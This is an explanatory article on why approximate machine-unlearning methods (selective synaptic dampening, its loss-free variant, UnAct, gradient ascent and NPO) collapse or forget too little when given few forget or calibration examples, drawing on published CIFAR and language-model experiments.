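# Why approximate unlearning methods become unstable when the forget set or calibration set is small

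## What do approximate unlearning methods do, and what does it mean for one to be unstable?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The exact method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. Because retraining is expensive, approximate methods instead edit the existing model to resemble one trained without the data, with no guarantee that it will match. Some of these methods work well when the developer can supply every example of the unwanted material, but ruin the model or leave it almost unchanged when the developer has only a handful.

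Most early work on unlearning responded to privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, counts this among the most frequently exercised data rights in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it, and the model may have memorised the record. The French regulator CNIL therefore holds, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), that people's rights extend to the model itself unless the model is anonymous. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that have little to do with privacy, including the removal of copyrighted books,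 artistic styles, toxic language, hidden backdoors and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

Unlearning is judged against retraining without the deleted data, because a model cannot carry the influence of data it was never trained on. But retraining a large model can be expensive. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, needed roughly 16 to 22 minutes on average to train a small image classifier, whereas the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models. CNIL accepts that such costs can justify refusing a request, such as a public figure's request for erasure from a large language model. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, describes an exact method that requires less retraining.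 It splits the training data into shards, so that a deletion request requires retraining on only one shard, but the developer has to set this up before the first training run.

Researchers state the goal of approximate unlearning as a comparison between two probability distributions. Training is partly random (the starting weights and the order of the data both vary), so retraining without the unwanted data can yield many slightly different models, and so can unlearning. An unlearning method meets the standard definition if, for every set B of possible models,

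Pr[unlearned model in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in B] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. For approximate methods on neural networks the values of ε and δ are generally unknown, as Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, point out, so researchers judge these methods by experiment. Without a known bound, the usual way to find out whether a method survives a small forget set is to run it on one.

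### Five photographs of cats

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on it and wants to remove the class "cat", but has only five cat images to work with.

The **target** is everything the model should forget, here all 5,000 cat images. The **forget set** is the part of the target that the developer gives to the unlearning method, here five photographs. The **retain set** is the training data whose effect on the model should remain, here the 45,000 images of the other nine classes or whatever sample of them the developer still has. A **calibration set** is data that a method uses, without training on it, to estimate a quantity that it then applies to the model, such as an average, a direction or a cut-off. The same data can be both a forget set and a calibration set, as when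 a method averages the network's responses to the five cat photographs and uses the average to decide what to change.

From here on, "calibration" refers only to estimating a quantity from data and then applying it. The word has other meanings in this literature. In machine learning generally, a calibrated model is one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" for tuning a threshold to the number of examples, and also for checking what a metric measures. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) uses "recalibrating" a language model's associations to mean editing facts.

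Approximate methods differ in what they do with the five photographs, and three families matter for what follows.

- **Dampening.** These methods estimate how important each weight in the network is to the forget set, compare that with its importance to the training data as a whole, and shrink the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) is the main example.
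- **Fine-tuning by gradients.** These methods resume training with a changed objective. The simplest, gradient ascent, pushes the model's error on the forget set up. Others train on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage, or give the forget examples wrong labels.
- **Estimating and applying.** These methods use a calibration set to find a direction or subspace in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the target, or a threshold that separates the target from everything else. They then erase, redirect or block whatever matches it.

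The categories overlap. A dampening method also relies on an estimated statistic, and some gradient methods first select the important weights and then train only those.

### Measuring the result

**Retain accuracy** is the share of correct answers on the data the model should keep, and **forget accuracy** is the share on the data it should forget. For class removal, Muizz and colleagues measure both on test images, using the nine remaining classes for retain accuracy and the removed class for forget accuracy. The right forget accuracy in that case is zero, because a classifier retrained without any cat images never answers "cat". In other cases it can be above zero, because a retrained model may classify some forgotten examples correctly after learning from similar ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the retrained model's forget accuracy as the goal.

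**Distance to retraining** combines the two in percentage points:

distance = |retain accuracy − retrained model's retain accuracy| + |forget accuracy − retrained model's forget accuracy|

The figures below come from experiments by Muizz and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using the small ResNet-18 network and the larger ViT-B/16.

| Model | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Distance to retraining |
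|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained without the class | 95.60 | 0.00 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, original model with no edit | 95.16 | 93.28 | 93.72 |
| ViT-B/16, retrained without the class | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, after SSD removed one class | 9.6 | 0.0 | 88.5 |

The ResNet-18 rows are averages over five classes, and the ViT-B/16 rows concern a single class. The original ResNet-18 differs from its retrained counterpart by 0.44 points in retain accuracy and 93.28 in forget accuracy. Its total distance of 93.72 is large because nothing has been removed from it. The edited ViT-B/16 matches its reference exactly on the forgotten class but has lost 88.5 points on everything else, and now does no better than guessing. Both models are about 90 points from retraining, but the ResNet-18 needs a stronger edit and the ViT-B/16 needs a much weaker one.

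**Collapse** is the loss of most of the retain accuracy, as happened with the ViT-B/16, and **under-forgetting** is leaving the target largely intact. Averaging over classes can mix the two. In the same study, SSD given five images per class on CIFAR-10 ended up 89.85 points from retraining on average, and at small sizes some classes collapsed while others barely changed. The distance alone doesn't show this, so retain and forget accuracy have to be reported with it. The "tug-of-war" score of Zhao and colleagues has the same ambiguity, because it multiplies how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one on the forget, retain and test sets, and a large gap on any of them pulls the product toward zero.

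A small distance to retraining can show that a model no longer predicts a class, but not that the class is gone from its internal representation. Muizz and colleagues got within 0.09 points of retraining on CIFAR-10 just by switching off the classifier's output for the unwanted class, which leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

### Three meanings of "unstable"

The word "unstable" covers three different findings about unlearning methods, and a method can suffer from any of them without the others.

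One meaning of "unstable" is that a method fails below some sample size. SSD removed a CIFAR-10 class almost perfectly when Muizz and colleagues gave it all 5,000 images (a distance of 0.29 points), but failed badly with five. This kind of failure doesn't have to be random, since a method may collapse the model in the same way every time it runs on five images.

Another kind of instability is variation in results between runs that should be equivalent. The developer might pick a different set of five cats (the **forget-set draw**), start from a copy of the classifier trained with other random numbers (the **training seed**), or change the random numbers that the unlearning method itself uses (the **unlearning seed**). A deterministic method doesn't vary with the unlearning seed, but Lanyon and colleagues show that its results can still differ greatly from one trained model to the next.

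The last meaning of instability is sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before running a method. A particular choice of settings is called an **operating point**. SSD has a threshold that controls how disproportionate a weight's importance must be before the method shrinks it. Muizz and colleagues found that, even with the entire class available, raising this threshold from 8 to 10 increased the average distance from 0.29 to 93.49 points, almost exactly the original model's distance. The method went from near-perfect forgetting to practically none.

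In practice these problems are easy to confuse. Suppose the developer tunes a threshold on 5,000 cat photographs, reuses it on five, and ruins the classifier. Five photographs may hold too little information for any threshold to work, the old threshold may be wrong for the new sample size, or these five photographs may be an unlucky draw. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that vary each factor separately, but many published comparisons vary only the sample size.

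### Few examples of a large target, or a small target

Five cat photographs can also represent two different requests. A photographer might ask the developer to remove her five pictures. Those pictures are then the whole target, and the reference is a model retrained on the other 49,995 images, 4,995 of which show cats. That model would probably still label her pictures correctly. Alternatively, the developer might want the classifier to stop recognising cats altogether, and have only those five pictures to work with. The target is then all 5,000 cat images, and the reference is a model trained without any of them. An edit that leaves forget accuracy near 90% could satisfy the first request and fail the second.

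Triantafillou and colleagues define this distinction formally. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S-full all training examples that express some concept or behaviour. They use "untraining" when the goal is a model retrained on D without S, and "unlearning" when the goal is a model retrained on D without S-full, even though the method receives only S. The two goals coincide when S contains all of S-full, and the task is "few-shot" unlearning when S is very small by comparison. Yoon and colleagues would nearly reverse this vocabulary, reserving "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset and using words such as "suppression" or "alignment" for removing behaviours. Since the two papers use the same word for opposite cases, it is safer to describe the cases directly, as a small target and as few examples of a large target.

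When the forget set is only a sample of a large target, retraining without that sample is the wrong reference. *Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (2022) tested the removal of a handwritten digit from a classifier with between 100% and 3% of the digit's images, and with a single image. When only some of the images were supplied, retraining without them left the classifier about as good at recognising the digit as before, because the rest were still in the training data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tampered with 1% of a training set and found that retraining without 80% of the tampered examples did not undo the harm. They observe that partial knowledge of the target makes unlearning a statistical problem as well as a computational one, because the method has to infer from the examples it receives what the missing ones have in common.

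A small target poses no such inference problem. Its difficulty depends on how far the model has memorised the examples. Researchers measure memorisation as the probability that a model classifies an example correctly when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. An ordinary cat photograph scores near zero, so leaving the model unchanged is close to correct. A cat mislabelled as a chair scores high, since no model would call it a chair without having trained on it, so the method must make a real but very narrow change. When Zhao and colleagues built forget sets from the 3,000 least memorised images, the original model already came close to the retrained one. High forget accuracy after unlearning therefore indicates under-forgetting only if the retrained model's forget accuracy is low.

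A deletion request from one person usually produces a small forget set, because the person's rights cover their own data. If the developer can find those records, the forget set contains all of them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) even defines an unlearning algorithm as one that takes a dataset, a model and a single record from that dataset. A request to remove a behaviour usually produces an incomplete forget set, because nobody can list every training example that contributed to, say, a language model's ability to explain how to make a bomb. Developers write or collect some representative examples instead, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that with large language models these may never have been in the training data.

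Some privacy requests are exceptions. Shrishak explains that in some facial recognition systems each person is a class, so one person's request means removing a whole class. Developers also cannot always find a person's records. In that case, CNIL allows the person to provide extra identifying material, such as an image. If someone sends three photographs and the training data contains forty more that the developer cannot trace, the deletion request supplies only a few examples of the data to be removed.

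## Why do methods that dampen important weights collapse when given few examples?

Dampening methods choose which weights to shrink by comparing each weight's average importance over the forget set with its average importance over the whole training set. Both averages are reliable when the forget set is an entire class of 5,000 images. If the forget set has only five photographs, the training-set average is still reliable, but a single unusual photograph can dominate the forget-set average.

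### Selective synaptic dampening, step by step

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) proposed SSD to remove data without further training. The method starts from the premise that large networks memorise some of their training examples. If a small number of weights store most of this memorised information, shrinking those weights should remove the examples without removing general knowledge, such as what a person looks like.

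SSD begins by measuring how important each weight is. For a single image, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight w is the rate at which the model's error on that image changes as w changes. Squaring this gradient and averaging over a set of images gives the importance of w to that set:

I(w) = average of (∂loss/∂w)² over the images in the set

These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a trained model, they approximate the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which measures how steeply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its trained value. They take much less computation than the exact second derivatives.

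SSD calculates the importance of every weight twice, once on the forget set (I_forget) and once on the full training set (I_all). It selects a weight if

I_forget(w) > α × I_all(w)

and multiplies each selected weight by

β = λ × I_all(w) / I_forget(w), capped at 1.

With λ = 1, a weight that is 10 times as important to the forget set as to the training data overall shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one that is 100 times as important shrinks to a hundredth. Foster and colleagues first considered setting the selected weights to zero, which would treat a weight just over the threshold the same as one far beyond it. The developer needs to compute I_all only once and can then discard the training data.

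Foster and colleagues chose α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets after a search on only two classes. For a dataset of faces, whose classes are more alike, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1. They list the choice of α and λ as a practical limitation, but a mild one, because their values of each stayed within one order of magnitude. SSD removed the class "rocket" from a 100-class model by changing only 1.7% of its weights. In all of these experiments, they gave SSD every image it was supposed to forget.

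SSD needs labels, because the loss depends on the correct answer. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, removed this requirement with a variant called LFSSD. It replaces the loss with the squared length of the model's output vector f(x), and the square of the gradient with its absolute value:

I(w) = average of |∂‖f(x)‖²/∂w| over the images in the set

The selection and shrinking rules stay the same. When LFSSD removed the "rocket" class with all of its examples available, it worked well for α between 5 and 25. At α = 1 it cut retain accuracy to 16.87%, and at α = 50 it left forget accuracy at 71.88%. Changing α alone can therefore make the method collapse or forget too little.

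### From one image to a whole class

Muizz and colleagues tested what happens when a method must remove a whole class but receives only some of its images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of 500 training images each) and on CIFAR-20 (the CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 classes of 2,500). On each dataset they removed five classes, one at a time, supplying between one image and the whole class. However many images they supplied, they compared the result with a model retrained without the entire class.

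At every size, SSD and LFSSD had the advantage of importances computed on the full training set. Each method kept the settings that had worked best with whole classes. The third method, Muizz and colleagues' own UnAct, changes a fixed share of the network's units instead of applying a threshold. The table gives distances to retraining, averaged over the five classes.

| Dataset | Method | 1 image | 5 images | 100 images | Whole class |
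|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSD | 91.85 | 89.85 | 33.76 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | LFSSD | 84.34 | 67.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | UnAct | 1.72 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-20 | SSD | 84.53 | 72.95 | 39.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-20 | LFSSD | 54.05 | 7.55 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-20 | UnAct | 7.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | SSD | 33.79 | 46.14 | 17.10 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | LFSSD | 18.97 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
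| CIFAR-100 | UnAct | 12.19 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

On all three datasets, SSD needed the whole class to come within a factor of two of its best distance. LFSSD needed far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, its distance fell to 0.74 with 25 images, and with 100 it did as well as with 5,000. It beat UnAct with five or more images on CIFAR-100, 25 or more on CIFAR-20, and 100 on CIFAR-10. Dampening therefore doesn't inherently require the whole class.

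On CIFAR-10, removing a single class lowered retain accuracy by up to 85.34 points with SSD and 86.09 with LFSSD, which leaves a ten-class classifier near chance. With one image, LFSSD's retain accuracy averaged 11.26%, so it must have collapsed on all five classes.

SSD's results were split between collapse and almost no change, so one class switching from failure to success moves a five-class average by 17 to 19 points. This alone may explain why SSD's CIFAR-10 distance rises from 33.76 at 100 images to 51.39 at 500 and then falls to 25.12 at 1,000.

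UnAct's retain accuracy was at most 2.45 points below the retrained model's. Its weaker results with one image, such as the 12.19 on CIFAR-100, are therefore mostly due to under-forgetting.

On ViT-B/16, SSD's distance was at least 88.78 at every size up to 500 images, while UnAct's was 12.63 with five images and 11.49 with the whole class. This comparison is weaker evidence about sample size than it appears, because SSD was already unreliable on this network when given complete classes, with an average distance of 33.74 and per-class distances from 1.8 to 88.5.

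Muizz and colleagues ran each method once, with a single training seed, on each of the ResNet-18 sweep's 125 combinations of dataset, class and size. The results show that five photographs can ruin a model, but not how often a different five from the same class would do so.

### How five images distort the ratio

Muizz and colleagues trace the collapse to the threshold rule. The number of weights that pass the threshold depends on a statistic estimated from the forget images. This estimate can be badly wrong, and nothing limits how many weights pass.

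Suppose a weight has a large gradient on 2% of images, whether or not they show cats, and almost none on the rest. It is no more important for cats than for other images, so its true ratio is 1 and SSD should leave it alone. But if one of the five cat photographs in the forget set is among that 2%, then 20% of the forget set produces a large gradient, compared with 2% of the training data, and the measured ratio is 10. That exceeds α = 8, the setting in the CIFAR-10 sweep, so SSD shrinks the weight to a tenth of its size. The probability that at least one of the five photographs produces a large gradient is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With 500 photographs, more than 80 would have to produce large gradients for the ratio to exceed 8. The expected number is 10, so the probability is practically zero.

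ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If they all behaved like this one, SSD would wrongly shrink about a million of them.

Larger samples still have this problem with weights that matter even more rarely. A weight with large gradients on one image in 5,000 has roughly the same 10% chance of reaching a ratio of 10 when the forget set has 500 images. This may be why SSD still failed at 500 and 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. When the developer supplies the whole class, the forget-set average is exact, so this kind of error disappears.

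A small sample can also make SSD miss weights it should select. Suppose a weight has large gradients on one in ten cat images and on no other images. Over the whole class its ratio is 10, so SSD selects it. But five randomly chosen cat images have a 59% chance of including none of the images with large gradients, in which case SSD misses the weight.

These errors are probably correlated across weights, which would explain why SSD's failures were so polarised. When a model classifies an image correctly and with high confidence, the loss is close to zero, and so are the gradients of nearly all its weights. On a hard image, the gradients can be large throughout the network. Five easy cat images may therefore leave almost every ratio below the threshold, while one hard cat image may push many weights over it together. This is an inference from the formula, but it also fits LFSSD's faster recovery.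 LFSSD doesn't use the loss, so its importances don't vanish on easy images, and it uses absolute values, which exaggerate outliers less than squares do.

### The same α is a different test at a different size

The effect of a given threshold depends on the size of the forget set, because the largest possible ratio of I_forget to I_all grows as the set shrinks. The forget images belong to the training set, so I_all includes their contribution. If the forget set holds n of the N training images, I_all is at least n/N times I_forget, so the ratio is at most N/n.

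For a complete CIFAR-10 class this ceiling is 10, so a ratio above 8 means that the class supplies more than 80% of a weight's total importance, which is a strict test. For five images the ceiling is 10,000, and the same ratio means only that they supply more than 0.08% of the total, so a setting tuned on whole classes becomes far more permissive when applied to a few images.

The ceiling is exact only when a method computes importance image by image, but the full-class results fit it well. On CIFAR-10, SSD practically stops forgetting when α reaches the ceiling of 10. On CIFAR-20, where the ceiling is 20, Muizz and colleagues found that raising α from 15 to 20 increased the distance from 0.27 to 89.68.

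### A possible bias in the code

The way SSD's code handles batches may make things worse. Lanyon and colleagues examined the original implementation and found that it averages the gradients within each batch of images before squaring them. The Fisher formula squares each image's gradient first. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² across images, the expected square of the average over a batch of B images is

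μ² + σ²/B

The σ²/B part is noise, which shrinks in large batches because positive and negative gradients cancel. SSD's selected batch size in the CIFAR-10 sweep was 256, but five forget images can only form a batch of five. The noise part of their importance would therefore be 256/5, or about 51, times as large as in the full-data importance. A weight with a mean gradient near zero and no special connection to cats would have an expected ratio of about 51, which is above the threshold of 8.

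This is an inference from Lanyon and colleagues' description of the code and the batch sizes in the sweep, but there is good reason to think it applies. Muizz and colleagues included the batch size in their hyperparameter search because the importance is averaged over batches. Importances computed image by image would not depend on the batch size, yet their results depend on it heavily. When they removed the CIFAR-100 class "baby" using all its images and α = 10, retain accuracy was 72.8% with batches of 64 and 2.0% with batches of 512.

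The bias can't be the whole explanation. With 500 or 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the forget batches are full or nearly full, so the inflation disappears, but SSD was still 51.39 and 25.12 points from retraining, respectively.

LFSSD would suffer less from this effect. Muizz and colleagues' version also averages within batches, but it takes an absolute value instead of a square, so the noise falls with the square root of the batch size. When five images are compared with batches of 64, the inflation is a factor of about 3.6.

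Lanyon and colleagues also wrote a corrected SSD that squares each image's gradient separately. Repeating the sweep with that version would show how much of the collapse comes from the original code. However, they did not retune α for it, and its results vary greatly with the training seed even with whole classes.

### When the small forget set is the whole target

Given five cat photographs, SSD makes the same edit whether the request is to forget all cats or only those five photographs, so a collapse would ruin the result in both cases.

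Small forget sets don't always lead to collapse. Foster and colleagues used SSD to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images chosen at random across classes. Retain accuracy fell only from 90.71% to 88.68% on average, and forget accuracy was 93.61%, close to the retrained model's 94.10%.

In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested forget sets of a single record. They trained small networks on 16, 64 or 256 combinations of a colour and a shape, then used each unlearning method to remove one combination. Their version of SSD used α = 10 and squared each record's gradient separately, which rules out the batch effect. After SSD, a statistical test detected the deletion in the model's output in about 2% of trials, as rarely as for the unedited model, compared with almost 100% after retraining. The test also rarely flagged combinations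 that were meant to stay. SSD forgot too little and showed no sign of collapse.

The task is too different from image classification to show whether the batch effect caused the collapse on CIFAR-10, but it does show that calculating importance correctly doesn't guarantee forgetting.

### Was the threshold simply wrong?

To check whether the settings alone caused the problem, Muizz and colleagues retuned α at every size. They tried values from 5 to 50, the range in the original SSD paper, and kept the one that brought SSD closest to the retrained model, which a real developer would not have. Each cell gives the distance with the original α, then the distance with the best α for that size.

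| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.85 → 87.47 | 72.95 → 64.62 | 46.14 → 46.14 |
| 10 | 77.02 → 77.02 | 57.46 → 55.91 | 45.57 → 25.17 |
| 100 | 33.76 → 31.20 | 39.23 → 22.48 | 17.10 → 5.31 |
| 500 | 51.39 → 8.91 | 18.02 → 1.83 | (whole class) |
| 1,000 | 25.12 → 23.03 | 13.61 → 0.72 | – |

A better threshold often helps SSD a great deal with a few hundred images, but with ten or fewer, SSD stays at least 25 points from retraining on every dataset.

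I would not read this as proof that no threshold works.

On CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, the best value at five images was 50. This was the highest value tried but far below the ceiling of 10,000, so a higher one might have done better.

On CIFAR-10, choosing the threshold with the smallest distance from retraining can also favour one that destroys the model over one that leaves it alone, because a collapsed model is about 86 points from retraining and an untouched one about 94. Most developers would prefer the untouched model. The test also used a single α for all five classes, although SSD was collapsing on some and barely affecting others, and it did not cover LFSSD.

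The sweep shows that five images contain enough information to suppress a class. UnAct came within 0.21 points of retraining with five CIFAR-10 images, and LFSSD came within 0.44 points with five CIFAR-100 images.

### Selecting by rank

A developer can avoid the unstable threshold by fixing how many weights to change and then picking the highest-scoring ones. With a bad sample, the method may still change the wrong weights, but it won't change more weights than the developer chose.

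Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, came close to this while trying to spare developers the tuning. Their adaptive SSD fixes λ at 1 and sets α automatically, so that the share of weights above the threshold is

log(1 + 100 × n/N) percent

With natural logarithms, this comes to 2.4% of the weights for a complete CIFAR-10 class. When forgetting the CIFAR-100 class "baby", ordinary SSD reduced ResNet-18's retain accuracy from 76.38% to 44.05%, while the adaptive version left it at 76.10%.

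Schoepf and colleagues tested forget sets that contained everything to be forgotten, and the formula uses the size of the forget set as the size of the target. Given five cat photographs, it would select about 0.01% of the weights, or roughly 1,100 of 11 million. That is about 240 times fewer than for the full class, which should prevent a collapse but looks likely to cause under-forgetting. The sweep did not include adaptive SSD.

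UnAct keeps the size of the edit constant. The last block of ResNet-18 produces 512 channels, each of which responds to some feature of the image, and the final classifier takes their average responses as input. UnAct runs the forget images through the network and ranks the channels by mean response. In its CIFAR-10 configuration, it multiplies the incoming and outgoing weights of the top 1% (six channels) by 0.01. It does this for 20 rounds, measuring the responses again each time, so at most 120 of the 512 channels can change, whether the developer supplies one image or 5,000. The method needs no labels, gradients or retained data.

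Muizz and colleagues credit the rank rule with preventing collapse, and the rule does limit the size of the edit. But UnAct also differs from SSD in using average responses, which are less erratic than squared gradients, and in leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The channels in the later layers are also already quite specific to particular classes. On CIFAR-10, the most responsive quarter carried 84% of the forgotten class's total activation and 19% of the other classes'. Five images might be enough to find such channels under almost any selection rule. Running SSD with a fixed share of weights, or UnAct with a threshold, would separate these explanations.

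Some of UnAct's results show that ranking is not enough. On ViT-B/16, ranking neurons by their positive activations left the model 95.41 points from retraining, and the method worked only after Muizz and colleagues scored each neuron by its contribution to the class's output instead. A developer can also fix too large a share of channels to select. Selecting the top half for 20 rounds on CIFAR-20 gave a distance of 77.69, even with the whole class available.

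Rank settings carry over between datasets better than thresholds. With settings chosen on the other two datasets, UnAct stayed within 3.46 points of retraining, while LFSSD left the CIFAR-10 model at 93.72, the same as with no edit. The ceiling on the ratio could explain this, since no ratio for a complete CIFAR-10 class can exceed 10, and LFSSD's best α was 10 on CIFAR-20 and 30 on CIFAR-100.

The cap applies to one request at a time. After five successive class removals on CIFAR-20, UnAct's retain accuracy had dropped to 70.1%, while SSD's was still 85.7%. UnAct also assumes that all the forget images come from one class. When Muizz and colleagues used it to remove five CIFAR-10 classes in a single request, its result was 84.76 points away from that of retraining.

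UnAct's small distances don't show that the class is gone. Switching off the classifier's output for that class, which requires no forget images, gave distances of 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100, better than UnAct with the whole class. Testing whether the class can still be detected inside the network reveals little about what unlearning left behind, because retrained models also score high. A linear classifier trained on the last-layer features to tell the class from the others scored at least 0.98 after every method and about 0.96 or higher on the retrained models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

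Relearning is a more informative test. Muizz and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for ten steps, using five forget images per step mixed with retained ones. Forget accuracy rose to 36.8% on CIFAR-10 and 83.6% on CIFAR-100 for UnAct, and to 68.1% and 40.2% for SSD. Models retrained without the forget class reached only 0.0% and 1.2%. On ViT-B/16, UnAct's forget accuracy returned to 87.3% after only five steps.

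## Why do gradient-based methods forget unevenly when the forget set is small?

Gradient-based methods make many small updates to a model, whereas dampening methods edit it once, by a formula. The results of gradient-based methods therefore depend on how long they train as well as on which examples they use. With a small forget set, these methods can damage the model, but in published experiments they more often forget too little.

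### Raising the error on purpose

Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set, and most methods combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. They minimise

loss = L_retain − γ × L_forget

where L_retain and L_forget are the average errors on the two sets and γ sets how strongly the method forgets. The error on one example is −log p. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label or, in a language model, to the whole recorded answer. As p approaches zero, −log p grows without limit, so the method can always reduce its loss by pushing p down further.

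Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. It compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer. In the form that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, use, the forgetting part of the loss works out to

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

w = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

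At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As p falls, w shrinks towards zero and the updates get smaller.

The setting β controls how soon they fade, and its effect is large because p is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the model now gives each of them half its original probability. Then p/p₀ is about one in a million. With β = 0.05, w is still 0.67, but it is 0.40 with β = 0.1, 0.12 with β = 0.2, and 0.002 with β = 0.5, where forgetting has practically stopped.

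### No natural stopping point

A retrained model usually gives a deleted example some probability above zero, as with the photographer's five cat pictures. *FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a method with access only to the forget set tends to push the probability below this level, which the paper calls over-forgetting.

Their proof uses random labelling, a method that gives each forget example a wrong label and then trains on it normally. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for the true class is p. Since p is always positive, every update lowers that score. The updates shrink as p falls but never reverse direction, and the forget set contains no information about where a retrained model would have ended up. Yu and colleagues extend the conclusion to other gradient-based methods, which differ mainly in how they compute the update.

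Plain gradient ascent pushes down the true class's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class, so the push grows as forgetting proceeds. For an image classifier, the push on a training image is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Ascent therefore starts slowly on examples the model has learned well and speeds up as the model forgets them. A short run may change almost nothing, while a somewhat longer run with the same settings may forget too much.

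The proposition describes where training leads if it continues, but not how far ten updates will go. It also matters most when the target is small. If the target is every cat image, the method should drive p towards zero, and the danger is instead that it also damages features cats share with dogs.

NPO doesn't solve the problem, because its loss is also lowest at p = 0. Its updates slow as p falls, but nothing in the loss marks where to stop. Training on the retain set helps, but not always enough. Yu and colleagues tested SalUn, which combines random labelling with retain-set training and updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. When they used it to forget 20% of CIFAR-100, the resulting model gave the forgotten images lower probabilities than a retrained model did.

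### What changes with only a few examples

Each update follows the average gradient of some forget examples. If the developer picks n examples at random from a large set of data to be forgotten, the error in their average gradient is proportional to 1/√n, so the error with 10 examples is about 2.8 times as large as with 80.

Training in batches doesn't remove this error. With a large forget set, the noise differs from one batch of eight to the next, so much of it cancels. With ten examples, the same ten gradients return on every pass and their shared error accumulates. After 50 batches of eight, a developer with plenty of data has averaged over 400 different examples, while one with ten examples has averaged over only those ten, which makes the error about six times as large.

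Repeated passes can also fit the wording of the examples instead of the knowledge to be removed. A language model can make a recorded answer less likely by avoiding one phrase, or by making common words less likely, while still retaining the fact. In a case study on Harry Potter, Yang and colleagues found that NPO lowered the probability of the word "the" by 38% but that of "Snape" by only 0.6%. Forgetting can be this shallow with large forget sets too. After a model was trained with NPO on the full books and a retain set, a prompt asking it to play a literary scholar raised its knowledge score to 39.69, close to the original model's 40.58 with the same prompt.

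A small forget set may also leave out parts of a large target. A hundred questions about Harry Potter can't mention every character, so forgetting the rest depends on the model linking them to the characters that are mentioned.

Finally, a small forget set often means less training, because developers usually fix the number of epochs (passes through the data), and a pass through ten examples takes very few updates.

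### Fixed epochs and fixed steps

With a batch size of eight, ten examples make one full batch and one batch of two, so five epochs give 10 updates. Eighty examples make ten batches, so five epochs give 50 updates. The alternative is to fix the number of updates and let the number of epochs vary.

| Forget examples | Updates in 5 epochs | Passes in 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 15 | about 17 |
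| 40 | 25 | 10 |
| 80 | 50 | 5 |

With fixed epochs, a method may forget less on ten examples than on 80 because it trains for a fifth as long. With fixed steps, it trains for the same length of time but repeats each of the ten examples five times as often as it would each of the 80, so it is more able to fit their wording. An experiment that reports only one of these designs can't show whether a method forgot less because it had too little information or too little training.

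Small leftover batches also distort the updates. Suppose ten forget examples are split into a batch of eight and a batch of two. If the method averages the error within each batch, each example in the smaller batch counts four times as much as each one in the larger batch, and half of all updates are based on only two examples.

A small forget set can also limit how much of the retain set the method uses. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) describes a common practice of pairing each forget example with one retain example. TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors, has forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 examples and uses five training epochs. With this pairing, training on 400 forget examples reaches at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain examples. By the same arithmetic, training on 40 reaches at most 200 of 3,960.

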